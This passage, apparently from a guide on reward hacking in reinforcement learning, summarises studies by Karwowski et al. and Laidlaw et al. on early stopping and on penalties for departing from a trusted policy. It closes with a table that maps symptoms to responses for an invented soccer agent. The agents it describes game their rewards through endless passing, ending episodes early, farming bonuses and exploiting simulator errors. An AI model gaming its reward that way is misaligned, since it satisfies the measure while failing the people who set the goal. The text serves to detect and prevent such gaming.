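In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) again found severe hacking in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, which supports the main finding. In the glucose task, they treated health as the true aim and cost as part of the proxy, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. They compared training methods, not network sizes, so their results don't show whether the sudden drops would recur. The possibility of such drops gives a soccer designer reason to repeat the tests after enlarging the network or training it for longer.

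### Stopping early

The invented team would have been fine if training had stopped at 20 million steps. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied when to stop training. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The researchers trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small artificial tasks, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

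Their geometric explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a region with flat boundaries, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary and can only move along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

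To apply the stopping rule, the designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training should stop once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the gain falls below half the maximum rate.

The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but agents lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the task. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could get worse, even if the actual one would have kept improving. If the designer guesses too small an angle, the protection may fail completely. In a full soccer match, measuring how often the agent takes every action in every situation would also take a lot of computation and be imprecise.

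Most designers will find it easier to stop training when the agent's goal difference against held-out opponents starts to fall. They are then using those opponents to choose which version of the agent to keep, so they need new opponents for the final test.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting how far the agent can depart from a trusted policy, one that already behaves acceptably. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the trusted policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the agent with a lower true reward than the trusted policy had.

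This fits everyday use of the term better than Skalse and colleagues' definition does, but the answer depends on which policy is chosen for comparison. In the invented log, the final team has a goal difference of −0.3. Its endless passing would count as hacking when compared with the policy from 20 million steps, which has a goal difference of 1.0, but not when compared with the one from 10 million, which has −0.8.

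Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy. The term χ² measures how unusual the new behaviour is. It is 1 if the new policy's situations and actions are, on average, twice as common as they were under the trusted policy, and 9 if they are ten times as common.

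Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. With χ² at 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. With χ² at 9, the formula gives −1, so the true reward may have fallen. The same rise in the proxy is therefore much less reassuring if the agent has found a new way to play.

They turned this into a training penalty on χ² and compared it with a penalty only on changes in the agent's choice of actions. The table shows the true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

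| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on changed actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on changed situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalising changed actions wasn't enough in the glucose task. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many hours it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a soccer player who drifts a few centimetres towards the corner flag on every step changes each action only slightly but can end up far out of position.

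These results are somewhat optimistic because the table shows each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward has to choose the strength some other way. The guarantee also requires a known correlation, and it doesn't cover an agent that does things the trusted policy never does. Like close imitation of people, the penalty can also rule out good play that looks unfamiliar.

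### From symptom to response

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the middle column gives the one to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward rises, goals fall and one term keeps growing | A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly | Pay it once, or charge for lost progress, then retrain without it as a comparison |
| Total reward and goals both stay low | Learning failure | Start with an easier task or weaker opponents, or add careful shaping |
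| Total reward falls while goals rise | Goals end episodes and cut off small rewards | Judge the agent by goals and shrink the small rewards |
| The agent stands still or never starts play | Playing costs more than it earns at the agent's current skill | Weaken the opponents, or make stalling cost as much as losing |
| The agent often ends episodes by falling or kicking the ball out | Ending the episode avoids later penalties | Charge for the remaining steps when the episode ends |
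| Goals come only just before time runs out | The agent farms a bonus first | Cap the bonus and test in full matches |
| The agent beats one opponent and loses to others | It exploits that opponent's weakness | Train and test against a more varied pool |
| Speed or kicking power collapses with a smaller time step | Numerical errors in the physics engine | Repair the simulator and retrain |
| The agent succeeds in a drill but not in a match | The drill has artificial conditions | Mix drills with whole matches |
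| The score from a learned reward rises while play gets worse | Errors in the reward model | Collect new judgements of the agent's current behaviour |
| The agent attacks the wrong goal after the teams change ends | It learned a different goal from the intended one | Vary the direction of play during training |
| Play suddenly gets worse with a larger network | The agent can now find an exploit that was out of reach | Go back to the earlier policy and check each reward term |
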